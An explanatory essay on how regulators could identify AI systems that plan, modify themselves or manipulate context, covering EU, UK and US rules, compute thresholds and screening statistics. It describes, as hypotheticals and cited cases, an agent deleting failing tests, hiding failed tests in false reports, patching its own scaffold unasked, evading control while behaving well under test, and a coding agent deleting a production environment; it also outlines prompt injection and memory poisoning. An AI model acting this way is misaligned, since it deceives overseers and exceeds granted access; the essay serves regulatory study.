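# How regulators can identify AI systems that plan, modify themselves or manipulate context

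## What planning, self-modification and context manipulation mean

Under capability-based regulation, how closely an AI system is reviewed depends on what it can do. Under other rules, it depends on the system's use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, or on the computing power used to train it. Planning over many steps, self-modification and the manipulation of information are among the abilities that concern regulators most. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists fourteen model capabilities as possible sources of large-scale risk, including long-horizon planning, the ability to self-improve or to modify the model's "own implementation environment", and the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

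An official who finds such an ability may place the system under heightened scrutiny, a tier of review above the one that ordinary AI systems receive. Under the EU code the full review includes testing by independent outside evaluators, and the code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. A developer may skip the outside evaluators for a model that is no riskier than one already through the process. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, follows the same logic, with stricter controls for systems that can do more and a lighter touch for the rest. (American constitutional lawyers use "heightened scrutiny" for something unrelated: the stricter tests that courts apply to certain laws, such as those that classify people by sex.)

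### Model, system and agent

Suppose a software company builds a coding assistant in stages. At first the assistant is little more than a model, a trained network whose weights (the numbers set during training) fix its behaviour until someone trains it again. A programmer pastes in a faulty function and the model returns a corrected one. The model's context is the text it works from when it produces its answer.

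Next the company adds tools by writing a scaffold, the code that feeds the model information, calls its tools and runs it in a loop. The assistant can now open files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The model, scaffold, tools and permissions together make up a system. This system is also an agent, because it pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own actions. The company then adds memory, a file of notes such as "the tests here need the old database driver", which the scaffold loads at the start of each session. Last, the company lets the assistant edit its own scaffold, so that it can add a tool or rewrite its standing instructions.

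British regulators divide agents into much the same parts. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a core of models and scaffolding that supplies planning, tool use and memory. It also sets out five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment, an "assistant" proposes next steps, and an "operator" carries out a bounded job once authorised. A "collaborator" starts work without constant prompting, and an "autonomous actor" manages resources and improves itself. In March 2026 the forum placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels. The coding assistant becomes an operator when it gets its tools.

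Whether a change produces a different AI system depends on where the regulator draws the system's boundary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts retrieval databases and particular kinds of prompts as part of an AI system, alongside its weights and architecture. On that reading, adding a line to the coding assistant's memory file makes it a slightly different system. But a certificate that covers only the model would stay valid from the first stage to the last, even though the assistant has gone from suggesting code to rewriting its own controls.

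### Agentic planning

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a careful definition of planning. It reserves the term "agentic planning" for systems that use a model of the world to make plans that serve their objectives, and then carry out those plans. The model represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and the system uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives.

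Agentic planning means making a plan in order to choose one's own next action, so merely producing a plan does not qualify. In Carlsmith's example, a language model completes the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan". It writes a plan, but not to choose what it does next. The same is true of the bare model in the coding assistant when a programmer asks for ten steps to migrate a database. Once the assistant has tools, it can carry out the first step, detect that the migration has failed, and rewrite the other nine. That is agentic planning, though the text of the original ten steps may be identical in both cases.

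Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is broader than many readers would expect. The system's objectives need not be a mathematical function, and it need not plan all the time, modify itself or learn while in use. A group of components can plan together even if no single component does. Carlsmith therefore counts the board-game programs AlphaGo and MuZero as agentic planners, but not thermostats, so a rule for "systems that plan" would cover a Go program. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies. Carlsmith worries about planners that also have advanced capabilities and "strategic awareness", meaning models of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

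Carlsmith also warns that it may not be easy to tell whether a system is planning. He wrote in 2021 about models that mostly produced text. Agents have since made part of the problem easier, because their logs show which actions they took and whether they changed course after a failure. It is still hard to see whether the network weighs consequences or repeats a familiar routine. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it is close enough to a planner that treating it as one predicts its behaviour. An official can apply that standard without settling what goes on inside the network.

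*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, from solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. In its account, only the human user has goal autonomy, while the agent receives solution autonomy and may adapt its means as new information arrives. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, gives a hypothetical example of an agent choosing the wrong means. A user asks the agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan.

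Some definitions draw the line elsewhere. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) quotes a common one in which agents themselves "set and update goals". The disagreement is partly about wording, since any planner breaks a goal into smaller ones. But the smaller goals can matter a great deal. If a programmer tells the coding assistant to make the tests pass, either "repair the parser" or "delete the failing tests" would work as an intermediate goal, and the programmer chose neither. A rule that depended on who sets the goals would give no clear answer in this case.

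### Self-modification

A system modifies itself when its own actions change how it will behave later. These changes range from saved notes, through new tools and rewritten scaffold code, to changed weights or a successor system. When the company ships a new version of the coding assistant, the system has not modified itself, because the change came from the company. The case is less clear when an engineer clicks "approve" on a patch that the assistant wrote for its own scaffold. Formally, the engineer made the change, but that description is hard to accept if the engineer approves forty such patches a day without reading them.

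Self-modification and planning can occur separately. The coding assistant could plan a long migration with fixed weights and no memory, and a much simpler program could add to its own notes without planning.

The EU Code of Practice covers self-modification in three separate entries: adaptively learning new tasks; self-replication, self-improvement and changes to the implementation environment; and automating AI research. The DRCF reserves self-improvement for its top level, which it called largely theoretical in March 2026, but the same paper lists storing memories of past interactions "to improve over time" among the things agents may ordinarily do. Both statements are reasonable in their own terms, so two honest developers with identical products could give opposite answers to a form that asked only "Does the system improve itself?"

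### Context manipulation

"Context manipulation" has three senses, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) writes an agent's context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where $p_t$ is what the user has typed, $d_t$ is data from outside such as web pages, $k$ is stored knowledge and $h_t$ is the history of the interaction. The agent takes the action $a_t$ that is most probable given $c_t$. That action then helps to produce the next context: $c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t)$. Behaviour can therefore change while every weight stays the same, because the agent's own actions, or somebody else's, have altered the context.

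Context manipulation can mean that a system edits its own context or memory. For example, when a coding assistant works for hours and its session outgrows the available space, it may replace the early part with a summary. If the summary omits the instruction "do not touch the billing code", the assistant carries out the later steps without it. This can happen without anyone intending it. This kind of context manipulation overlaps with saved notes, the lightest form of self-modification.

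The term can also mean that a system shapes what people see and believe. For example, the coding assistant might disable a failing test and then report that every test passes. The EU Code of Practice's category of "harmful manipulation" covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. Misleading one programmer falls well short of that, but the code also covers deception of a system's own overseers under loss of control.

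Security researchers use "context manipulation" differently, to mean an attack in which an outsider alters the agent's context. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in a comment in a public code library, and a coding assistant reads the file and follows the instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. *ARGUS* (2026) lists where it can enter: retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory records, installed skills, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. *ARGUS* defines the attack as successful when the planted text changes the agent's next action to one that is not equivalent for the task. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes a more lasting version, in which an injected instruction leads the agent to store a false summary that misdirects it in later sessions.

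Susceptibility to such attacks is a weakness, not a capability. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the security risks of AI. A high success rate therefore means different things to an official depending on the test. In a persuasion test it shows that the system is powerful, but in a prompt injection test it shows that the attacker succeeded, and a less capable system may do worst. Weak defences can still justify a closer look, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use all of its capabilities.

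No law appears to use the term "context manipulation". The closest legislative language is about deceiving people. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Trahan's office in the US House of Representatives, would count certain uses of "deceptive techniques" by a model against its developer as critical safety incidents. A legislator who borrowed the term "context manipulation" from the security literature could regulate a vulnerability while intending to regulate an ability.

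### Why the three belong together

Testing before release relies on the assumption that the system will behave in use much as it did in the test. Planning weakens this assumption because testers see only a few of the routes an agent might take. With ten possible commands at each step, a task of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ routes. Self-modification weakens it more directly, since the system in use may no longer be the one that was tested. Context manipulation can put an unchanged system in situations that no tester tried, and a system that misleads people can make the test results unreliable.

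Reed and colleagues adopt the term "runtime behavioural drift" for part of this, the shift in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate. They argue that regulation normally assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activity, and that autonomous AI undermines both assumptions. Knowledge is also scattered, because the developer knows the model's failure modes but not its eventual use, and the firm that uses it may never hear of those failure modes.

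The three abilities differ only in degree from what is already common, since every language model responds to its context and companies update ordinary software every week. Testers cope with variation by sampling, which works as long as later use resembles the sample. A system that chooses its own steps, rewrites its own instructions or takes in a stranger's text can start to behave in ways the sample didn't cover, without any decision by the company that had it tested.

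The DRCF seems less concerned than Reed and colleagues. It holds that existing British rules still apply to agents and that a system's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. The two positions are compatible, because Reed and colleagues also hold the regulated firm primarily responsible. But they question whether anyone at the firm could have foreseen the harm, and a review before use has to address that question.

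### Capability, propensity and affordance

A system that can do something may not do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. An affordance is what the system's surroundings let it do, such as internet access, credentials or money. For the coding assistant, the three differ as follows.

| | Planning | Self-modification | Manipulating people |
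|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | It can complete a week-long database migration | It can write a working patch for its own scaffold | It can write a convincing false status report |
| Propensity | It looks for a way round when a permission check blocks the plan | It patches the scaffold when nobody asked | It conceals a failed test |
| Affordance | It holds credentials for the live server | It has write access to the scaffold's code | Its reports go straight to the person who approves releases |

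Some experimental evidence supports measuring propensities separately from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. The study built benchmarks for four propensities, namely a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Each task suits a certain range of the tendency, so too much can hurt performance as well as too little. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance, and predictions improved when they took propensity into account. These results support the distinction in general, but none of the four traits is a tendency to self-modify or deceive, so an official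 cannot apply the numbers to those tendencies.

The EU Code of Practice has a separate list for each of the three. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. The code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. Other documents use these terms differently, which can easily mislead readers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* uses "capability" for the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, and "affordance" for the system's components and design. By that definition, the coding assistant gains a capability when someone gives it a password.

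Stix and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to a system and affordances as extrinsic. They add permissions, the authorisations under which a system may use what is available to it. They advise policymakers to begin with the extrinsic factors, since researchers still understand too little about how the intrinsic ones contribute to a loss of control. This advice is practical because a company can withdraw a coding assistant's write access in an afternoon, whereas nobody can say with confidence what the assistant would tend to do with it. But the extrinsic factors are not wholly separate from the intrinsic ones. Stix and colleagues warn that future, highly advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions.

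## Choosing what triggers a review

A full review can take outside evaluators a month, so a regulator with hundreds of systems on its register cannot fully review every one. It needs a trigger, a fact that determines which systems get a full review and can be established more quickly than the review can be done. Proposals draw on five kinds of fact: the inputs to development, measured capability, features of the system's design, its affordances in use, and the developer's own declaration under its safety framework. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

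| Trigger | Cost of checking | What it misses | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (training compute, spending, revenue) | Low: a few figures that an auditor can compare with hardware and accounts | Small models with strong abilities; abilities that come from the scaffold | Train just under the line; copy a large model's abilities into a small one |
| Measured capability | High: weeks of expert work, again after each major change | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or never look for | Submit the model with a weak scaffold; train it to do badly on a known test |
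| Design features (writable memory, access to its own code or training) | Low to moderate: read the configuration and try the access | Planning and persuasion, which need no special feature | Ship the feature switched off and let customers turn it on |
| Affordances in use | Low for one deployment, high for thousands that keep changing | Anything that happens before deployment | Divide the permissions among several agents; add some after the inspection |
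| Developer's declaration | Very low for the regulator, since the developer does the testing | Firms without a framework; abilities that the framework omits | Draw vague lines, test lightly, or rewrite the framework |

Measured capability is the trigger closest to what worries regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from an advocacy group, sorts systems into risk tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence. But an official has to run an expensive test to learn whether it was required. The tests also need agreed methods. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), from a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, urged the US government to lead in writing formal standards for measuring long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and the subversion of controls. It also asked the government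 to consider requiring reporting and outside oversight, but above "some threshold of scale" rather than a level of measured capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned from a group of experts, likewise found triggers based on evaluation results promising but not yet practical.

Design features are easier to check. Lahiri (2026), in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its identity, list of tools and standing instructions in ordinary text files. The agent can read and write those files and run code, and it keeps its memory between sessions. Lahiri separates agents that work to a fixed schedule, agents that can change when and how often they act, and agents that create tools or communication channels nobody designed. An official could turn these categories into tiers, although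 Lahiri's examples are illustrations and don't show how often agents reach the top one. This trigger is too broad. By early 2026 some 240,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked OpenClaw, and a rule on writable memory would catch every installation, including those that only sort e-mail. Write access also isn't evidence of skill, since a weak model that can edit its own scaffold will mostly break it.

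The affordances of any single deployment are recorded, so the company that runs the coding assistant could list the assistant's credentials in an hour. But one model may have thousands of deployments, and developers disclose little about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about downstream impact in a 2024 index. The report suggests gathering usage data from the firms that host models, which can count downloads and queries. These counts would help a regulator decide where to look, but they wouldn't show which permissions each customer has granted.

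The fifth trigger uses the safety frameworks that developers already write. These have an if-then structure, which *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, traces to a question each developer must answer: what could a model do that the firm would be unprepared to handle or secure today? The answers become capability red lines, and when a model crosses one, the firm must tighten information security or add other safeguards. For the coding assistant, the commitment might be that if it can rewrite its own scaffold without help, it loses write access until two engineers have approved each patch. A regulator can add its own "then" by requiring the firm to report whenever a model crosses a line. But the developer chooses the line, the test and the date of the test, so if a report would delay a launch, the firm has a reason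 to test late or not at all.

### Training compute as a first filter

An official can estimate training compute on the back of an envelope. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives a common rule of thumb for language models,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so $C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer knows both numbers before training starts, which means that a regulator can apply the filter to a model that does not yet exist. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models before release, considers compute the most effective filter available at that stage.

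Training compute is also a partial guide to a model's ability. Most language models share one basic architecture and differ mainly in size and in the amount of training text, and researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between compute and performance. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, a response to the draft of the California report, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues therefore call compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. They say any definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. Of these four criteria, compute best meets the requirement to be clear.

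They also prefer compute to thresholds based on the developer, such as revenue. Revenue shows whether a firm can afford a review, but not whether its systems are harmful, so it works better as an addition to a compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the state's law uses annual revenue above $500 million to single out the well-resourced firms among frontier developers. It includes affiliates' revenue, so a firm can't avoid the threshold by moving a model into a subsidiary.

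Supporters of compute thresholds mostly claim only that they are useful as a filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, further removed from it than capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy. The paper holds that a compute threshold has its own function and cannot replace a capability threshold. An official who clears a system on compute alone is using a filter to make the final decision.

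### What compute no longer measures

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Each operation also gets cheaper, so more firms can afford to cross it, and the regulator's workload grows. *Certified Safe* combined the two trends in 2024 and forecast that a model with the capabilities its threshold implied, which then cost over $150 million to train, would cost $1 million by 2028, with the cost falling by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

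It is also hard to decide when to move a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies that the threshold should rise as those models grow. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A regulator will raise the threshold to watch the newest models, or lower it to catch a particular dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler allow for a threshold below the level of the most advanced models if society adapts too slowly to what models can do.

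In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a test for US legislation that combines compute and financial thresholds. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the test would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending condition covers well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. The financial conditions also exempt small firms that train dangerous models cheaply, and according to the forecast above, such firms should become more common. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, and it proposes to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds.

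A more serious problem is that training compute leaves out inference compute, the computation done when a system is used. A scaffold can have a model draft fifty plans, score them and pursue the best, and none of that work counts toward the training total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and more capable model. A regulator that used training compute to decide how closely to examine each model would have given more scrutiny to GPT-4.5. This is a weaker objection to using training compute as a first filter, because a low enough threshold would catch both models.

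Osogami gives four reasons to doubt that regulators could count inference compute as well. First, its relation to performance is much less settled than that of training compute, and varies with the task and the model. Second, several parties can run the same agent in parallel, and the more that do, the greater the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. Third, it is unclear what counts as a single run when one agent stores results that another picks up later. Fourth, an agent may search at length for a good sequence of steps, then retrain its model to produce that sequence at once, so that using the same ability afterward takes very little compute.

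### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

All five triggers rest on the assumption that a review can find out what an official needs to know. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, dispute this for what they call long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to take the actions that bring it the most reward.

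In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, Cohen argued that a very advanced agent of this sort would have an incentive to escape human control. To maximise its reward fully, it would have to remove whatever might interrupt the supply, including people who can switch it off. A tester can check whether the agent would act on that incentive by giving it a real opportunity to escape, but this is dangerous because it may succeed. The tester can instead stage a false opportunity, such as a simulated network with no way out, but this works only while the agent believes the simulation is real. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until its release, so the tester can learn nothing from its good behaviour. Cohen warns that years of successful tests on less perceptive agents would not show that the method works on more perceptive ones.

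Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls. Cohen would set the threshold by listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the compute and the kind of training that could produce them. He admits that compute is a crude measure and that the rule would block some harmless systems. He would allow models that purely imitate people, and he would relax the rule once researchers knew how to make long-term planning agents safe.

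Direct published replies to the argument are hard to find. Cohen said in the interview that academics who disagreed mostly called the subject speculative or said that other risks worried them more, and neither response addresses the argument. Work on related questions offers better objections, starting with which systems belong in the class. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the possibility that a set of specialised tools could together behave as an agent, and a rule about what an algorithm is "designed" to do would miss such a set. Current chatbots are also hard to classify. Cohen calls them a hybrid because they are technically reinforcement learners but get most of their strength from imitating human text.

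Osogami finds the proposed prohibition compelling but doubts the means of applying it. The only specific criterion he finds in the paper is compute, which has all the weaknesses just described, especially for agents that plan at the time of use.

Cohen's argument also depends heavily on the words "sufficiently capable". He grants that staged tests will work for a while, so the argument gives no reason to stop testing today's agents. It does imply that a clean result deserves less trust as agents improve, but he doesn't say when the result becomes worthless. The argument also applies mainly to tests of propensity. Officials don't need to offer an agent a chance to escape to find out whether it can finish a week-long project, though an agent that recognises tests might hide its ability too.

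The argument depends heavily on the length of the planning horizon. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. However intelligent it was, it would have no reason to influence anything outside. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also singles out long-term planning as especially dangerous, because any plan to take control of humanity would be complex and slow. Bengio is an author of both papers, so the second adds little independent support. Still, if the horizon matters this much, a regulator should ask developers how far ahead they trained an agent to pursue reward, a design feature they can state in a sentence.

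### Limits on autonomous operation

Osogami would regulate what agents do rather than how they are built. Designers can exclude plainly dangerous actions, so each remaining action is harmless in normal conditions, but long sequences of these actions can be dangerous. He therefore proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. A regulator may allow sequences of length $T$ once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length $T-1$ carry very low risk. Unlike earlier methods of limiting an agent's impact, counting actions does not require observing the state of the world.

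The developer would file a description of the actions the agent may take on its own, the cap and how actions are counted toward it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. For the coding assistant, the cap might be fifty actions, and a programmer would have to review its work at the fiftieth. Editing a file or running the tests would count as one action, but generating a word would not.

This scheme is practical for an official because a log can show whether the agent kept to the cap. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as one action, and one command can start a script that performs ten thousand operations. Osogami leaves open which actions should count, and he has no solution for separate agents whose work combines by chance. He also suggests that the agent could track its own actions and stop at the limit, but this is a poor safeguard if the agent can edit its own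 scaffold, so the counter should be kept where the agent can't change it.

Moving from sequences of $T-1$ actions to sequences of $T$ is less cautious than it looks. Each extra action multiplies the number of possible sequences, so even complete knowledge of the shorter sequences covers only the beginnings of the longer ones. A regulator that accepts each small extension can also get from fifty actions to a million without any single extension seeming worth refusing.

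*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. Four characteristics increase it, especially together: how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on the method, how directly it affects the world without human intervention, how strongly it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. The paper suggests a threshold of agency above which systems could be forbidden in consequential sectors such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military.

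The two proposals can give different results for the same machine. A factory robot that makes ten thousand welds without supervision would exceed almost any limit based only on the number of consecutive actions. Chan and colleagues hold that such robots are autonomous but lack agency, since they do only what their makers intended within the factory. Their answer seems better here, but they offer no scale for the four characteristics and no rule for weighing them against each other. An official could therefore use the characteristics to structure an interview with a developer, but would struggle to defend a refusal based on them. Chan and colleagues also note that agency can emerge from general improvements without anyone building it in, which is a reason to repeat the interview when the model changes.

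### A worked example of screening

The rarer a capability is, the larger the share of false alarms among the systems a trigger flags. For example, a regulator might have 200 systems on its register, 10 of which have the capability in question. If its trigger has a sensitivity of 90%, it flags nine in ten of the systems with the capability, and if it has a specificity of 90%, it clears nine in ten of those without it. The trigger would then flag 9 of the 10 systems with the capability and 19 of the 190 without it, so only 9 of the 28 flagged systems would have the capability.

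In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $p$ of systems that have the capability, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

which here is $0.045/(0.045+0.095)$, or 32%. If only 2 of the 200 systems had the capability, the same screen would be right about 8% of the time. A flag is therefore a reason to look further and a weak ground for refusing approval.

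Regulators could add a second test that takes 20 working days per system, compared with one day for the screen, and has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The table gives the average outcome of four procedures, assuming the tests err independently.

| Procedure | Working days | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all 200 | 200 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Long test on all 200 | 4,000 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
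| Screen all, then long test on the 28 flagged | 760 | 8.55 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Two different screens on all, then long test on any system that either one flags | 1,320 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Screening first takes less than a fifth as many days as testing everything and produces about one false alarm instead of nine or ten, but it misses roughly one more system. Reversing the order would flag the same systems, because a system must fail both tests either way, but it would take 4,019 days, so the quicker test goes first.

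The long test can remove the screen's false alarms, but the regulator never runs it on systems that the screen wrongly cleared. So the first stage should err towards flagging too many systems. In the last row, the regulator uses two triggers of different kinds, for example training compute and write access to the system's own code, and gives the long test to any system that meets either. Together the triggers catch 99% of the systems with the capability, but they add 560 days of work compared with a single screen.

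Real triggers will perform worse than the table shows if they make mistakes on the same systems, as they would with a small model whose developer leaves write access for customers to switch on. A compute trigger also becomes less sensitive as training becomes more efficient. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, a regulator that relied on it alone at the first stage would miss five of the ten systems before the long test began.

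## Writing the definitions into law

The screening example assumed that a system either has a capability or lacks it. Officials can sort real systems this way only after someone has defined the capability in terms that will withstand scrutiny by the developer's lawyers. Legislators have mostly avoided writing such definitions. The laws in force select models by training compute and systems by use, and the most detailed legal wording on self-modification is in American bills that Congress has not passed.

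### European law

Under Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, an AI system works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, and "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a spam filter and an agent that rewrites its own scaffold both count as AI systems, and neither term distinguishes them.

The Act's heavier duties depend on what a system is for. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The paper concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The coding assistant could plan for a week and rewrite its own controls without being classed as high-risk,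 while a simple program that ranks school applicants would be.

An agent rarely has only one intended use, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make it harder for a provider to stay out of the high-risk tier by disclaiming the risky ones. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone does not help if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

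Even within the high-risk tier, some requirements fit agents badly. High-risk systems must be accurate, for example, which assumes that there is a right answer. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention, where no single output is correct. The paper also cites an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. The Act would classify an agent like Kiro by its intended purpose, so the agent's ability to delete a production environment would affect its classification only indirectly.

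Use-based rules are defensible because harm happens in use. In 2022 the British government argued for regulating the use of AI "rather than the technology itself", a position that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces through a decade of UK policy. This approach works well for a program with one job, but nobody can list all of an agent's uses when the provider submits its documentation.

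The Act does classify general-purpose models by capability. A model falls into the stricter class, "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, though a provider may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of business and individual users. Under benchmarks, the annex includes the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can reach. Planning and adaptation can therefore help bring a small model into the class, but the annex sets no level for either. The only number it fixes is 10,000 registered business users in the EU, as a measure of reach.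 The Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined safety benchmarks as a further criterion, which could separate equally capable models by how safely they behave.

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to naming all three capabilities, among the fourteen listed in Appendix 1 of its safety and security chapter. The appendix doesn't specify how many hours make a planning horizon long, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that saves a note from one that retrains its own weights.

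Developers use the list in Appendix 1 to work out what could go wrong with a model that is already in the regulated class. The list doesn't decide which models belong to that class, so it doesn't need exact definitions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two tracks. In the first, the developer starts from the listed capabilities and asks whether they create a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, significant for the EU and able to spread at scale. In the second, the developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Self-modification is not one of the four, though it would naturally come up under loss of control. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories also agree to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, according to the probability and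 severity of harm. That is sensible for a list of things to consider, but if a regulator copied the list into a rule with penalties, firms would have to guess what the rule covered.

### American statutes and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta reports took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

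SB 53 deals with planning and self-modification through their results and defines neither. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes mass casualties or very large losses from a model evading the control of its developer or user. Its critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. An official can recognise these events more easily than a latent ability, but only after they have happened.

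The law also requires large developers to publish frameworks with their own capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy in its original 2024 survey had such thresholds, for abilities such as autonomous replication and automated AI research. So the definitions of self-improvement that most affect American developers are largely their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

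The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as S. 2938, goes further. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. Developers of systems above $10^{26}$ operations would have to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", mainly to direct what the programme looks for. The term covers AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of the following:

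- autonomous and effective operation for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives;
- performance that matches or exceeds people's across most domains or tasks;
- a potential ability to "independently modify or enhance its own functions", where the changes might plausibly let it escape human control.

The last item is the most useful legal wording on self-modification so far, because it ties the change to a consequence. An assistant that notes which database driver the tests need is not circumventing anyone's control. But the item also includes the words "potentially" and "plausibly", which make it so loose that most agents with write access to their own code would meet it. The definition as a whole is narrower, because a system must meet "all" of the items. An agent that rewrites its scaffold but cannot match people across most domains falls outside it, however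 hard the agent is to control.

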